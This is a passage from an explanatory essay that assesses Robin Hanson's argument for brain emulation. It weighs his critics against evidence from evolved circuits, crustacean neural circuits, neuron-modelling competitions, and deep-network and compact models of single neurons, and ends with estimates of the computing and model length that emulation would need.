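Hanson replies that evolution has put brains under enormous pressure to perform particular functions, which gives them a structure that the weather lacks. A commenter on Lee's post, TJ Parker, added that emulators of computers leave things out too. An emulator of a 1980s arcade machine runs all the old games, but it doesn't reproduce what happens when a diode fails or the machine overheats. People who write emulators can learn from the designers' specification what to ignore. Neuroscientists have to find this out by experiment, changing one quantity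 at a time and watching whether the cell's outputs change. That could take a very long time, but the lack of a specification doesn't mean that the cell can't be described more simply.

Lee's worry about growing errors is more serious. In a weather model, a small error today becomes a large one in two weeks. Another commenter on Lee's post explained that forecasters deal with this by running the model ten times from slightly different starting points. If it snows in Peoria in three of the runs, they announce a 30 per cent chance of snow. No single run can be trusted to predict next month's weather, but every run produces realistic weather, with storms and seasons of about the right kind. An emulated worker would similarly need to behave realistically, even if it didn't do what the original person would have done on a given afternoon.

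Some errors also die out on their own. A spike is nearly all-or-nothing, so if a model's voltage is slightly off but still crosses the threshold, the neuron sends the same spike and the voltage error isn't passed on. The spike may come a little early or late, and the model will occasionally add or miss one.

Lee could argue more narrowly that errors matter when they all push the same way. A weather model that gets clouds slightly wrong gets the climate wrong as well as the forecast. Similarly, if every modelled inhibitory neuron, the kind that quietens other neurons, were a few per cent too weak, the whole network might drift towards a seizure. Living brains correct some of this drift through feedback, weakening synapses when a neuron has been too active for too long, and the models would need that feedback too. Lee is right that small errors can ruin a simulation, but he gives no reason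 to think that these errors must, and the evidence from drugs suggests that brains can tolerate some disturbance.

### Protein folding after AlphaFold

Lee used protein folding as a comparison for computing the whole from known parts. Hanson replied that folding proteins, like the weather, have no signals to protect, so nobody should expect decoupling in either.

AlphaFold's success at predicting the shapes of proteins is awkward for both Lee and Hanson. One of Lee's commenters had already explained why the problem might be more tractable than Lee thought. The hardest cases aren't solved in nature either, because real proteins fold through random motion and natural selection tends to eliminate those that fold unreliably. An evolved system may therefore be much more predictable than an arbitrary one governed by the same physical laws, which is close to what Hanson believes about brains.

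But the proteins proved predictable even though, by Hanson's account, they lack the property that was supposed to make brains predictable. The model that predicts them is also complex. The 2021 version of AlphaFold has about 93 million parameters, fitted to roughly 170,000 known structures. At 16 bits each, the parameters take 186 megabytes, about thirty times the illustrative 6 megabytes that the last section allowed for the models of all brain cell types combined. If each of 3,000 cell types needed a model that large, *c* would exceed half a terabyte.

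Nobody has shown that neurons need anything like this. But the example shows that researchers can get a useful model of a biological part without finding a short one, if they have enough data to train a network. This would help emulation in practice but weaken Hanson's reason for expecting it, which is that cell models should be simple.

AlphaFold doesn't simulate the folding, whereas an emulation has to follow each cell from moment to moment. Folding is NP-hard because it involves searching an astronomical number of possible shapes for the one with the lowest energy. Running cell models forward involves no such search, and the computing required grows roughly in proportion to the number of cells and synapses. It may still require far too much computing if each model is very detailed.

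### Whether "signal processor" is only a metaphor

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's at George Mason, objects to the argument's starting point. In *The Metaphorical Fallacy*, published on Bet On It, he says that Hanson calls the mind a computer, notes that people can move a computer's data to another computer, and concludes that they could do the same with a mind. He compares this to arguing that cars eat oats because cars are mechanical horses and horses eat oats.

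Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that he meant the word "computer" literally. He says that, according to standard theory, brains exist to process signals, and that the standard theory of signal processors implies other hardware could do the same processing. Someone may reject either theory, but would need a better reason than that "computer" is a metaphor.

Caplan later wrote on Econlib (2012) that Hanson had admitted in conversation to using "signal processor" so broadly that it covered everything, even a rock, which "processes" signals about the mass of other objects by moving or staying put. If everything is a signal processor, we learn nothing about the brain by calling it one.

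He would be right about a definition that broad, but Hanson's 2011 argument uses a narrower one, in which something has shaped the system to keep a relation between inputs and outputs. Nothing has shaped a rock to do that. One of Caplan's commenters, Lawrence D'Anna, offered an engineer's test that a rock also fails. Signal processors have high input impedance and low output impedance, so they draw very little current from whatever feeds them and can drive the next device without their own output dropping. This lets engineers connect devices without each one disturbing the one before it.

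Neurons pass a rough version of D'Anna's test. At a chemical synapse, a spike in the sending cell changes the voltage of the receiving cell, but the receiving cell's voltage has hardly any direct effect on the sender. Some neurons are exceptions because they have direct electrical connections or send chemicals backwards across the synapse. A cell model can include these signals as further inputs and outputs.

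In an abstract on Philosophy of Brains, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini and the neuroscientist Sonya Bahar defend a modest version of Hanson's starting point. They hold that neural processes are computations in a generic sense, and they reject the common view that this means digital or analogue computing. Halassa, in *Is the Brain a Computer?*, also thinks that neurons and circuits almost certainly transform inputs into outputs by identifiable rules, though nothing in the brain resembles a laptop's central processor. These views are enough to answer Caplan, but they don't fully support Hanson, because a system can compute in the generic sense without being well shielded. Whether neurons are well shielded is a biological question, and on that question Jones's objection is stronger than Caplan's.

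### Molecules and layers

Jones thinks the phone chip is predictable only because people designed it with a clean separation between its digital logic and its physics. He sees no reason for evolution to have done the same. In a brain, he says, the information it processes keeps altering the hardware, as synapses grow and shrink with use. He says one process underlies all of this, in which large molecules change shape when their surroundings change. Ion channels open when the voltage across the cell's membrane shifts. Proteins at the synapse release the neurotransmitter, and other proteins on the far side bind to it.

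He also cites work by Dennis Bray, who showed in 1995 that a single protein can act as a logic gate. Chemicals that bind to the protein switch its activity on or off, and its products can then act on other proteins. An amoeba hunts for food using only circuits like these. Neurons inherited the same machinery and added fast electrical signals. Jones therefore thinks a true simulation of a brain has to include its molecules.

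Hanson replies that evolution does design things, with separate parts for separate jobs, such as one main system for moving blood and one main type of muscle. He adds that engineers already build chips that rewire themselves. A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a grid of simple logic units whose functions and connections depend on stored settings, so a signal can change what the chip will do next.

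The example of organs is weaker than it looks. One commenter on Hanson's blog compared organs to the pages of a book, and said that such divisions don't make emulation easier. Another argued that engineers build in clean layers because they have to explain their designs to each other, and that evolution had no such constraint. The second commenter accepted that signal processing might greatly reduce the number of quantities that matter in a brain, but expected far more to remain than in any layer people can understand.

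Still, Jones moves too quickly from the claim that molecules carry out signalling to the claim that a model must track those molecules. Suppose a patch of membrane has 10,000 ion channels, each open half the time at random. The fraction open will usually be within about half a percentage point of 50 per cent, because the typical fluctuation is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000) = 0.005. A model can then track one number, the fraction open, instead of the states of 10,000 channels. If a tiny synapse has only ten channels, the typical fluctuation is about 16 percentage points, so the model also needs a random term, but it still doesn't need the state of each channel.

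Averages of this kind work when many similar molecules do the same job side by side. They work less well for the chains of chemical reactions that strengthen or weaken a synapse, where a small number of molecules may hold a memory for years. Jones points out that the parameters in the equations for a synapse differ between synapses and change with use, so someone would have to measure them in each one. This makes the scan much harder, but it needn't make the rules longer, since the same equations can apply to every synapse of a given type.

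### Circuits that evolved on real chips

The best counterexample to Hanson comes from electronics. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex had a computer evolve a circuit on an FPGA, as described in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996). The computer started from random settings, loaded each candidate onto a real chip, scored how well it worked, and bred the next generation from the better ones. The circuit had to tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone without a clock or extra components (Elektor, *Circuit Shorts*, 2021). After thousands of generations, a circuit of at most a hundred logic units could do it.

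Thompson then tested which units the circuit needed by fixing them at a constant value. He could fix many of them without harm, but fixing certain others impaired the circuit's performance, even though no chain of connections led from them to the output. They must have been affecting the rest through a physical side effect that the chip's designers had meant to suppress. The circuit also performed worse when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip. A copy of only the logical wiring would have left out part of how the circuit worked, which is why a commenter on Overcoming Bias cited the circuit against Hanson.

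The circuit shows that selection can produce a signal processor without producing good decoupling. Each candidate had to work only on one patch of one chip, in one laboratory, so nothing penalised a circuit for relying on the quirks of that patch. Thompson later scored candidates on several chips at different temperatures, so that a circuit which relied on the quirks of one chip would do badly on the others. Selection did produce decoupling when conditions varied enough to reward it, and *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (Thompson and Layzell, 2000) examines how a circuit became robust under this kind of selection.

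Brains mostly resemble the later experiment. A gene that helps to build neurons has to work in millions of bodies, which differ in their other genes, diet, temperature during a fever and chance differences in how they grew. Selection should therefore shield neurons from whatever varies between bodies. The pressure to shield them from things that hardly vary, such as the body's salt concentration, should be much weaker. Those things cause little trouble for emulation, because a model can treat each as a fixed number.

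A brain learns, however, by adjusting one particular set of neurons in place, much as Thompson's first circuit evolved on one particular patch of silicon. If a neuron has an odd shape or an unusual mix of channels, learning might come to depend on that feature. The scan would then have to record such oddities, and a standard model of that cell type would be inaccurate for that neuron. This dependence must have a limit, since the brain replaces most of its proteins within days or weeks. A memory that lasts for decades can rest on a pattern that the cell rebuilds as its proteins wear out, but not on the exact state of any one protein molecule.

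### Many settings with the same rhythm

In lobsters and crabs, a small group of neurons drives the stomach muscles in a steady three-phase rhythm. In *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder reduced this circuit to a computer model of three cells. They gave each cell several possible mixtures of ion channels and each synapse several possible strengths, then ran every combination, more than 20 million in all. Over 400,000, about 2 per cent, produced a rhythm within the range recorded in real animals. Some of these had very different channel mixtures and synapse strengths but almost identical rhythms.

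This supports Hanson, since a modeller who wants the right rhythm doesn't need the exact settings of any particular lobster. Specifying one particular combination out of 20 million takes about 24 bits. But if someone lists the combinations in a random order, a working one should turn up within the first fifty or so, and writing down its place on the list takes only about six bits. Most of the information in the settings therefore isn't needed to make this rhythm.

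Even so, the settings matter in a way that the position of an atom in a phone chip doesn't, because about 98 per cent of the combinations failed. A strong synapse may work only if some channel is weak, so changing either one alone can stop the rhythm. Marder and other colleagues had earlier found, in a model of a single neuron, that averaging the settings of several working versions could produce one that didn't work. A model built by scanning channels in one animal and synapses in another, then combining the averages, could fail in the same way.

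The study also found the stability in the circuit rather than in its individual cells, which differed from one working version to the next but together produced the same rhythm. Selection acts on whether the lobster digests its food, so each cell's behaviour can vary if other cells compensate. Step 3 of Hanson's argument may therefore be truer of circuits than of single cells. Emulators could then get some individual cells wrong, but only if the errors compensated for one another, and nothing guarantees that they would.

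Two circuits that produce the same rhythm can still differ in other ways. In later experiments on crabs, Marder's laboratory found that rhythms which look alike at normal temperatures break down in different ways when the animals' nervous systems get too hot. A model that matches a circuit under ordinary conditions may therefore fail to match it under extreme ones. This matters little for an emulated office worker, because the simulation would never have to reproduce an overheated brain.

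### Whether the levels come apart at all

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru argue that the brain's levels can't be separated. Their statement in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026) lists three properties that set biological computation apart. This computation combines discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry. It has no boundary between algorithm and implementation, because causes act across ion channels, dendrites, circuits and the whole brain at once. The need to save energy also shapes all of it. They conclude that changing the implementation changes the computation.

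Hanson's argument leaves out the energy that shielding takes. A digital chip uses power to keep its 1s and 0s far enough apart that noise can't confuse them. A brain runs on about twenty watts, so evolution may have let useful physical effects leak into the signalling wherever that took less energy than keeping them out. Thompson's first circuit is a small example, since it did a great deal with very few parts by using physical effects that a human designer would have suppressed. Evolution probably had to trade the energy saved by coupling signalling to the rest of the cell against the reliability gained by shielding it.

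The crustacean model counts against the strongest reading of Milinkovic and Aru's claim. Prinz and her colleagues changed the implementation drastically and often got the same rhythm. Milinkovic and Aru could answer that the rhythm is only one aspect of what the circuit computes. But if they count every physical difference as a computational difference, their claim is true by definition and no longer shows that a simpler model would do the job worse.

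They are also mainly interested in consciousness. They accept that digital systems may become more capable, and they don't restrict minds to living tissue, but they think a mind may need hardware that works physically like a brain. SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) repeats a neuroscientist's question about why anyone would think this about consciousness when nobody thinks it about other things the body does, such as controlling movement. Consciousness may be a special case, but that wouldn't affect whether a cell model can reproduce what a cell sends to other cells. For Hanson's bet, coupling between levels means that the cell models need more variables. For instance, if electric fields in the tissue affect when neurons fire, a model has to include the fields.

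### How large a reduction follows

Hanson's argument makes it very likely that a brain cell's signalling can be modelled without including every physical detail of the cell. Brains keep working while their molecules jostle, wear out and get replaced, which would be impossible if the signals depended on every detail. But he says only that the signals are typically "a tiny fraction" of the physical quantities. The total number of quantities is enormous, so this leaves a wide range for how many a model would need to include.

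By Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, recording the state of every molecule takes about 3.6 petabytes per neuron. If shielding cuts this by a factor of a million, each neuron still needs 3.6 gigabytes, and a whole brain needs about 300 exabytes. They estimate that a model tracking only spikes and the state of each synapse needs less than 100 kilobytes per neuron, a reduction by a factor of about forty billion. Hanson's argument fits both reductions equally well, though the second is nearly forty thousand times larger.

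A cell with few signals can still follow complicated rules. Suppose a cell has ten inputs and one output, each either on or off. A table of its responses has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, one-bit entries, one for each pattern of input. With forty inputs, the table takes about 140 gigabytes, and most such tables can't be compressed much. A neuron has thousands of inputs. Even if the rest of its chemistry had no effect on its signalling, it might have no simple model, because the rule that connects its inputs to its output could be almost arbitrary.

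Real neurons are far simpler than that. Much of what they do is close to adding up their inputs, and they build their responses from a limited set of channels and shapes. But people learned this by studying neurons, and it doesn't follow from decoupling. For *c* to be smaller than *b*, Hanson needs short rules as well as few signals, and only measurements of real neurons can show how far their rules depart from simple addition.

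## How complicated a model of one neuron has to be

In 1907 the French physiologist Louis Lapicque compared the membrane of a nerve to an electrical capacitor with a leak. His idea survives as the leaky integrate-and-fire model, the simplest neuron model still in wide use. Inputs add charge to the membrane, the charge leaks away, and the neuron fires if its voltage reaches a threshold. Between spikes, one equation covers everything:

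C × dV/dt = I − (V − E) / R

Here V is the voltage across the membrane, I is the incoming current and E is the voltage at rest. C, the capacitance, sets how much charge it takes to change the voltage, and R, the resistance, sets how slowly the charge leaks away. When V reaches the threshold, the model records a spike and resets V to E.

Suppose the resting voltage is −70 millivolts, the threshold is −50, R is 100 megohms and C is 200 picofarads. A steady current of 0.3 nanoamps raises the voltage by 1.5 millivolts in the first millisecond. In the next millisecond it rises by only 1.425 millivolts, because some charge now leaks out. The voltage passes −50 in the 22nd millisecond, the neuron fires, and the cycle starts again, which gives about 45 spikes per second. With a current of 0.19 nanoamps, the voltage levels off at −51 and the neuron never fires.

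This model neuron fires at even intervals while the current lasts. Many real neurons fire quickly at first and then slow down, which neuroscientists call adaptation. A modeller can add adaptation by making each spike raise the threshold for a while, which takes one or two more equations.

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley went further in 1952 with a model of the squid's giant axon. Their equations describe how the membrane's channels for sodium and potassium ions open and close as the voltage changes. The modeller no longer has to specify a threshold or the shape of a spike, because both follow from the behaviour of the channels. A many-compartment model divides the cell's dendrites and body into hundreds of short pieces and applies equations like these to each one. Each piece has its own voltage and mix of channels and passes current to its neighbours, so the full model has thousands of equations.

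Gerstner and Naud (2009), in *How good are neuron models*, describe a long-standing split between experimenters, who tend to prefer detailed models, and theorists, who prefer simple ones. Unlike threshold models, detailed models can predict how a neuron responds when the temperature changes or a drug blocks some of its channels. For an emulation, the question is how much of this detail a model needs to produce the right spikes under ordinary conditions.

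### Predicting the spikes of real neurons

From 2007 to 2009, neuroscientists ran yearly contests to find out how complicated a model of one neuron has to be. In the 2009 contest, experimenters injected a fluctuating current into a living neuron through an electrode and recorded its spikes for a minute. They repeated the same current 13 times in a pyramidal neuron (the main excitatory type in the cortex) and 9 times in an inhibitory interneuron. Contestants received the full minute of current but only the first 38 seconds of spikes, and had to predict the spikes in the remaining 22 seconds.

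The repeats matter because a neuron doesn't respond identically each time, so no model can predict it perfectly. Naud and Gerstner (2012), in *Can We Predict Every Spike?*, explain how the contest allowed for this. A predicted spike counted as correct if it fell within 4 milliseconds of a real one. Suppose a neuron and its model each fire six times in a second, and three of the spikes match. The raw score is 50 per cent, but random firing at the same rate would produce about 0.29 matches by chance, and correcting for that lowers the score to 47 per cent. The judges then divided this by the score from comparing the neuron's repeats with one another. If that was 60 per cent, the model would have predicted 79 per cent of what was predictable.

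The winning entry was an integrate-and-fire model whose threshold jumped after every spike and then fell back at three different speeds. Only three of its parameters had to be fitted by exhaustive search, fewer than in any other entry. Naud and Gerstner's chapter gives two figures for its score on the pyramidal neuron, 76 and 72 per cent of what was predictable. A plain leaky integrate-and-fire model could score at most 38 per cent on the same task, so the adapting threshold roughly doubled the score. On the interneuron, the best predictions reached about 100 per cent.

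Gerstner and Naud concluded that simple models with adaptation could predict all the predictable spikes in tests of this kind. The models did so for the interneuron but missed a quarter of the predictable spikes in the pyramidal neuron. Extra biological detail didn't obviously help. The best detailed model was submitted after the deadline and would have come third. Detailed models have many more parameters to tune, so this result may be due more to the difficulty of fitting them than to any fault in their equations.

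Scores also depended heavily on the current. The best entry for the main task scored 82 per cent in 2007 and 91 per cent in 2008, with different kinds of input each year. Even so, Jolivet, Schürmann and colleagues (2008), in *The quantitative single-neuron modeling competition*, found the same pattern in those first two contests. The best models extended the standard leaky integrate-and-fire model with a second variable for adaptation, recovery after a spike or a moving threshold.

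The few cells in a contest might have been unusually easy to model. The Allen Institute ran a much larger test, fitting models to 645 neurons from the visual cortex of adult mice (Teeter, Iyer and colleagues, 2018, *Generalized leaky integrate-and-fire models classify multiple neuron types*). Each neuron received three-second bursts of noisy current, centred just below, at and just above the level that makes it fire. The researchers fitted the models to one set of bursts and tested them on another with the same statistics. They measured how much of the variation in spike timing each model explained at a resolution of 10 milliseconds, again as a share of what the neuron's own responses to repeats of the same current explained.

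The plain leaky integrate-and-fire model, with five parameters, scored a median of 70 per cent. The most elaborate version, with five changing quantities and fifteen parameters, scored 78 per cent, though Teeter and colleagues could fit it to only 253 of the cells. The elaborate version did better on inhibitory neurons (84 per cent) than on excitatory ones (75 per cent), and scored 97 per cent on one common inhibitory type. The plain model's 70 per cent can't be compared with the 38 per cent in the contest, because the two tests used different currents and different time windows.

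The institute's own detailed models scored 65 per cent when their dendrites only conducted current passively, and 69 per cent when the dendrites had active channels. The comparison is unfair to the detailed models, because the institute had tuned them to reproduce other features of the recordings, such as the shape of the voltage. *Systematic generation of biophysically detailed models for diverse cortical neuron types* reports that models which matched those features closely usually predicted spikes well too, with notable exceptions in both directions. One of the simple models also got worse at predicting spikes when Teeter and colleagues gave it more realistic rules for resetting the voltage.

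Teeter and colleagues say that the precision a network model needs is unknown, so nobody knows whether 78 per cent is enough to model a brain. The missing 22 per cent would do little harm if the errors were scattered at random, but a lot if they came when the cell was doing something important.

### Dendrites that do their own processing

These tests mostly inject current straight into the cell body. In a living brain, that current comes from thousands of synapses on the dendrites, and the dendrites may transform the signals on the way. A model that passes the tests could therefore leave out much of what the neuron does.

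One part of the 2009 contest dealt with this by adding a second electrode, high in the dendrites and more than half a millimetre from the cell body. A threshold model with two extra equations for the dendrite won, capturing 84 per cent of the predictable spikes. That is encouraging for simple models, but two electrodes poorly imitate thousands of synapses that switch on and off at different places.

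In *Pyramidal Neuron as Two-Layer Neural Network* (2003), Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel activated dozens of scattered synapses in a many-compartment model of a pyramidal neuron from the hippocampus, and looked for a simpler formula that would predict how fast the cell fired. The formula that worked has two stages. Each thin dendritic branch adds up its own inputs and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve, so that weak input has little effect and the effect of strong input levels off. The cell body then adds up the results from the branches, and the total determines how fast the cell fires. The formula has the same structure as a small artificial neural network with one hidden layer, in which each branch is a hidden unit.

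A neuron modelled as a single point, which adds up its inputs and turns on if the total crosses a threshold, can't compute some very simple functions. The usual example is exclusive-or, where the output should be on only if exactly one of two inputs is on. Each input alone must be strong enough to cross the threshold, so both together cross it too, and the output is on when it should be off. Artificial neural networks solve the problem with an extra layer.

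Albert Gidon and colleagues, in *Dendritic Action Potentials and Computation in Human Layer 2/3 Cortical Neurons* (2020), found that a single human dendrite might be able to compute exclusive-or. They recorded electrical pulses from dendrites in tissue that surgeons had removed from patients' brains. The pulses were largest when the input was just strong enough to trigger them, and shrank when it was stronger. If either input alone triggers a large pulse and both together trigger a small one, the dendrite computes exclusive-or. The researchers demonstrated this in a computer model with pulses like those they had recorded. It remains unclear how often a living brain uses this ability.

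Both results show that neurons can compute more than a simple sum, but neither shows that a good model of them has to be long. A programmer can make a model neuron compute exclusive-or by replacing a curve that only rises with one that rises and then falls, which takes perhaps two more parameters. Poirazi's formula needs one curve, which every branch can share, and a record of each synapse's branch, which a scan would supply.

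### A deep network that imitates one neuron

Critics of simple neuron models most often cite a result from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) examines how large an artificial network has to be to imitate a single cortical neuron, including its synapses and dendrites.

No laboratory can control every synapse of a living neuron, so the researchers trained a network to imitate a simulated one. The simulation was a many-compartment model of a large pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, built from the traced shape of a real cell. They fed it random patterns of spikes through excitatory and inhibitory synapses spread over all its dendrites, and recorded its voltage and output spikes every millisecond. The resulting dataset has 1,278 input channels. The network learned to predict the simulated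 neuron's output from its recent input, and the researchers tested it on patterns it had not seen.

The researchers first tried the method on a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. A network with a single hidden unit, trained on 5,000 seconds of activity, imitated the neuron almost perfectly. This showed that the method doesn't make every neuron look complicated.

The pyramidal neuron was much harder to model. The researchers tried many ordinary fully connected networks, and none fit well. A temporal convolutional network, which slides the same filters along the input over time, did. It had seven layers of 128 channels each and about ten million parameters. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the required depth as five to eight layers. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a page from the researchers' own brain research centre,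 equates this to 600 to 900 of the simple artificial neurons that the field has used since the 1950s.

The network explained 94.6 per cent of the variation in the simulated cell's voltage. For spikes, its AUC was 0.991. AUC is the chance that a model gives a random millisecond with a spike a higher score than a random millisecond without one, and guessing gives 0.5. High AUCs can mislead because spikes are rare. If a neuron fires once a second, a model that wrongly predicts a spike in 1 per cent of the silent milliseconds produces about ten false spikes for every real one. The difference between 0.91 and 0.99 therefore matters much more than it seems to.

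The researchers suspected that the complexity came from NMDA receptors, which sit at many excitatory synapses. An NMDA receptor passes much current only if the neurotransmitter has reached it and the voltage around it is already raised. When several neighbouring synapses are active together, each raises the voltage for the others, so their joint effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. The current also lasts for tens of milliseconds, so the timing of earlier inputs matters. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulated cell, a fully connected network with one hidden layer was enough to imitate it.

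So one kind of molecule, the NMDA receptor, accounts for most of the network's depth. The detailed simulation uses a single short equation to describe how the receptor responds to voltage, and applies it at every excitatory synapse. The deep network wasn't given this equation, so it needed millions of parameters to learn the equation's effects at synapses all over the neuron's branching dendrites.

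### The same cell with a few thousand parameters

If a network with ten million parameters can imitate a neuron, the simplest adequate model is no larger than that network and may be much smaller. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues suspected that the network was large because its structure suited the task badly. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), they designed a model with a structure closer to a neuron's and trained it on the same data.

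Their model has a small set of memory units, each fading at its own speed. Every millisecond, a unit keeps a fixed fraction of its old value and adds a change that depends on the current inputs and the state of all the units. A unit with a timescale of 25 milliseconds keeps 96 per cent of its value each millisecond, so about 37 per cent remains after 25 milliseconds. A small network with one hidden layer computes the changes, and the model computes its spikes and voltage from the memory units.

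This version used about 53,000 parameters to reach the accuracy of the deep network. A second version, which first adds up the inputs on each dendritic branch as Poirazi's formula does, needed only 8,104. The smallest version to reach the same accuracy had 5,329, nearly two thousand times fewer than the deep network. A plain leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with 1,280 parameters scored an AUC of 0.912 on the same data, which is far too low to match the deep network.

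More than half of the model's 5,329 parameters are the strengths of individual synapses, because it has 45 branches with 65 synapses on each. An emulator would get these strengths from the scan, so they belong to the brain's learned content and not to the cell model. That leaves about 2,400 parameters for the rule that turns inputs into spikes. In the integrate-and-fire neuron, all but two of the 1,280 parameters are synapse strengths. The experiments of Spieler and colleagues support the need for part of the increase from two parameters to about 2,400. The fit got clearly worse when they gave the model fewer than about ten memory units or removed the hidden layer. The branches helped only when neighbouring synapses stayed together, so the shape of the cell matters too.

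Even 2,400 is an upper bound, because the deep network and the smaller model were both imitating a computer program that exactly describes how the simulated cell behaves. Detailed models of single neurons have close to a hundred parameters, according to Naud and Gerstner, plus the traced shape of the cell, which a scan would supply. The detailed simulation may therefore have the shortest description of the three accurate models, but it runs several orders of magnitude slower than the deep network.

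A more serious worry is that the target simulation might not behave like a living neuron. A model that closely imitates the simulation will also lack whatever its builders left out, and the Allen Institute's detailed models explained only about two-thirds of the timing of real spikes. Better tuning would probably raise that figure, but nobody has yet shown that any model predicts a living pyramidal neuron's spikes accurately from the activity of all its synapses.

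### Human neurons

These networks imitate a rat neuron, and human cortical neurons are larger, with longer dendrites. Idan Segev, who helped develop the deep network, told Medical Xpress (2021) that he wanted to use the method to compare species. If a network needs seven layers to imitate one cell and nine to imitate another, the difference roughly measures how much more processing the second cell does.

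Ido Aizenbud and colleagues in Segev's group have since made such a comparison in *What Makes Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons Functionally Complex* (2024). They scored simulated rat and human neurons by how well an artificial network of fixed design could learn to imitate them. The human neurons were significantly harder to imitate. The researchers traced this mainly to the larger area and different branching of human dendrites, and to human NMDA receptors, which are more numerous and respond more sharply to voltage.

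If this is right, cell models fitted to rodents will be too simple for a human brain. But the differences are in size, shape and the settings of a known mechanism, so a detailed model can represent them all with a different traced shape and different values for its existing parameters. The extra complexity would mostly mean more computation, because the model would have more compartments to update.

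### What the tests leave out

All of these models have fixed synapses, so a brain built from them could not learn. Spieler and colleagues trained their model on samples half a second long, while the chemical changes that store a memory take minutes or hours. The models also leave out glia and treat neuromodulators such as dopamine as fixed.

Fredrik Johansson and colleagues reported in 2014 that a single Purkinje cell in a ferret's cerebellum can learn to pause its firing a set fraction of a second after a signal, even when the signal reaches it directly through its input fibres. This suggests that the cell stores the length of the interval internally, which a model made only of adjustable synapses and a threshold cannot do.

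These omissions are the best reason to think that published neuron models are too simple. It is hard to say how much longer an adequate model would be, but as a generous guess, suppose the chemistry of learning at a synapse takes 500 reactions with four parameters each. That adds 2,000 parameters to a cell type's model, and another 2,000 if the cell has a second type of synapse with entirely different chemistry. A separate model for each type of glia adds more. A model with 2,400 parameters would roughly double or triple in length, while a detailed simulation with 100 parameters would become about 20 to 40 times longer. Both would still be far shorter than the deep network, because the same reactions occur at every synapse of a type, so they need to be described only once. Identifying the reactions that matter would take a great deal of laboratory work, and this is the strongest point made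 by Hanson's critics.

Gerstner and Naud concluded from the contests that every neuron is different, so modellers should tune the parameters to each cell instead of looking for *the* model of a pyramidal neuron. The contestants could do this because they had recordings of the living cell's spikes. Someone emulating a brain from a scan of preserved tissue would have no such recordings and would have to work out each cell's parameters from its shape and chemistry.

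Knowing the cell's type helps only a little. Teeter and colleagues grouped their neurons by the fitted parameters alone and compared the groups with the genetic lines of mice that the neurons came from. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the match was about 0.18. The genetic lines are an imperfect guide to cell type, so the match with true cell type may be better. But if the parameters vary a lot between cells of the same type, the scan has to measure them in each cell, and nobody has shown that a scan can.

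### What it costs to run them

More complicated neuron models need more computing. The table shows the operations needed to run 86 billion neurons of each kind in real time. The first two rows are based on counts of 5 and 1,200 operations per neuron per simulated millisecond, which the engineer and neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich gave in 2004. These counts leave out the work of delivering spikes to synapses. The last two rows are based on an assumed two operations per parameter per millisecond.

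| Neuron model | Operations per second for a brain | Chips at 10¹⁵ operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 1 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 10¹⁷ | 100 |
| Spieler and colleagues, 8,104 parameters | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1,400 |
| Beniaguev and colleagues, 10 million parameters | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 1.7 million |

A leading AI chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. A real emulation would need more chips than a calculation from this speed alone would give, because moving data also takes time.

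The estimate in the last row is probably too high even if the deep network is the right model for large pyramidal neurons. About 69 billion of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which are tiny and have only about four short dendrites each. If only the cortex's roughly 16 billion neurons need the deep network, the total falls to about 3 × 10²⁰.

The most thorough study of the brain's computing power is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) by Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy. In one of his methods, he assumed that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and that each spike takes 1 to 100 operations to handle. Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. After comparing this with other methods, he thought 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely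 than not be enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 10²¹.

Carlsmith estimated how much computing a machine would need to do the brain's tasks given the right software, which is a lower standard than running a model of every cell. An emulation has to compute everything its cell models include, whether or not the tasks require it. Using the deep network for each neuron would put the computing an emulation needs at the top of his range, and using the smaller model of the same neuron would reduce it by a factor of about 1,200. Modelling slow chemistry would add less computing than the number of reactions suggests, because a computer can update a quantity that changes over minutes far less often than one that changes in a millisecond.

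### Whether this reverses Hanson's comparison

The amount of computation needed to run a model doesn't affect *b* and *c*, which are lengths. To see what the neuron models imply for *c*, we can again assume an illustrative 3,000 cell types, with 16 bits per parameter. The fifteen-parameter models from the Allen Institute would then take 90 kilobytes for all the types together. Detailed simulations with a hundred parameters per type would take 600 kilobytes, plus one shared program to run them. The rule in the smallest model from Spieler and colleagues would take about 14 megabytes, and the deep network would take 60 gigabytes.

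The two smaller models of the same cell show that most of the deep network's length is unnecessary. Otherwise, its 60 gigabytes would be a serious problem for Hanson, because they could easily exceed the length of a design for a mind. If learning adds 4,000 parameters to each type, the detailed simulations come to about 25 megabytes, and models as long as Spieler's come to about 38. The figure of 3,000 types also leaves room for glia.

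It may also be unfair to count the deep network's parameters at all. A computer found them by training on examples, and *b* leaves out whatever an AI system learns that way. If the comparison leaves out fitted parameters on both sides, the deep network is reduced to a short description of its layers and a training procedure.

The evidence on single neurons therefore raises the estimate of how much computation emulation needs, perhaps by a factor of thousands, but the cell models would still not be very long. It gives Hanson's critics no reason to put *c* above some tens of megabytes, unless living neurons depend on processes far more varied than those in the detailed simulations. A critic who accepts that figure can still reverse Hanson's conclusion, but only with a design for a mind that is even shorter.

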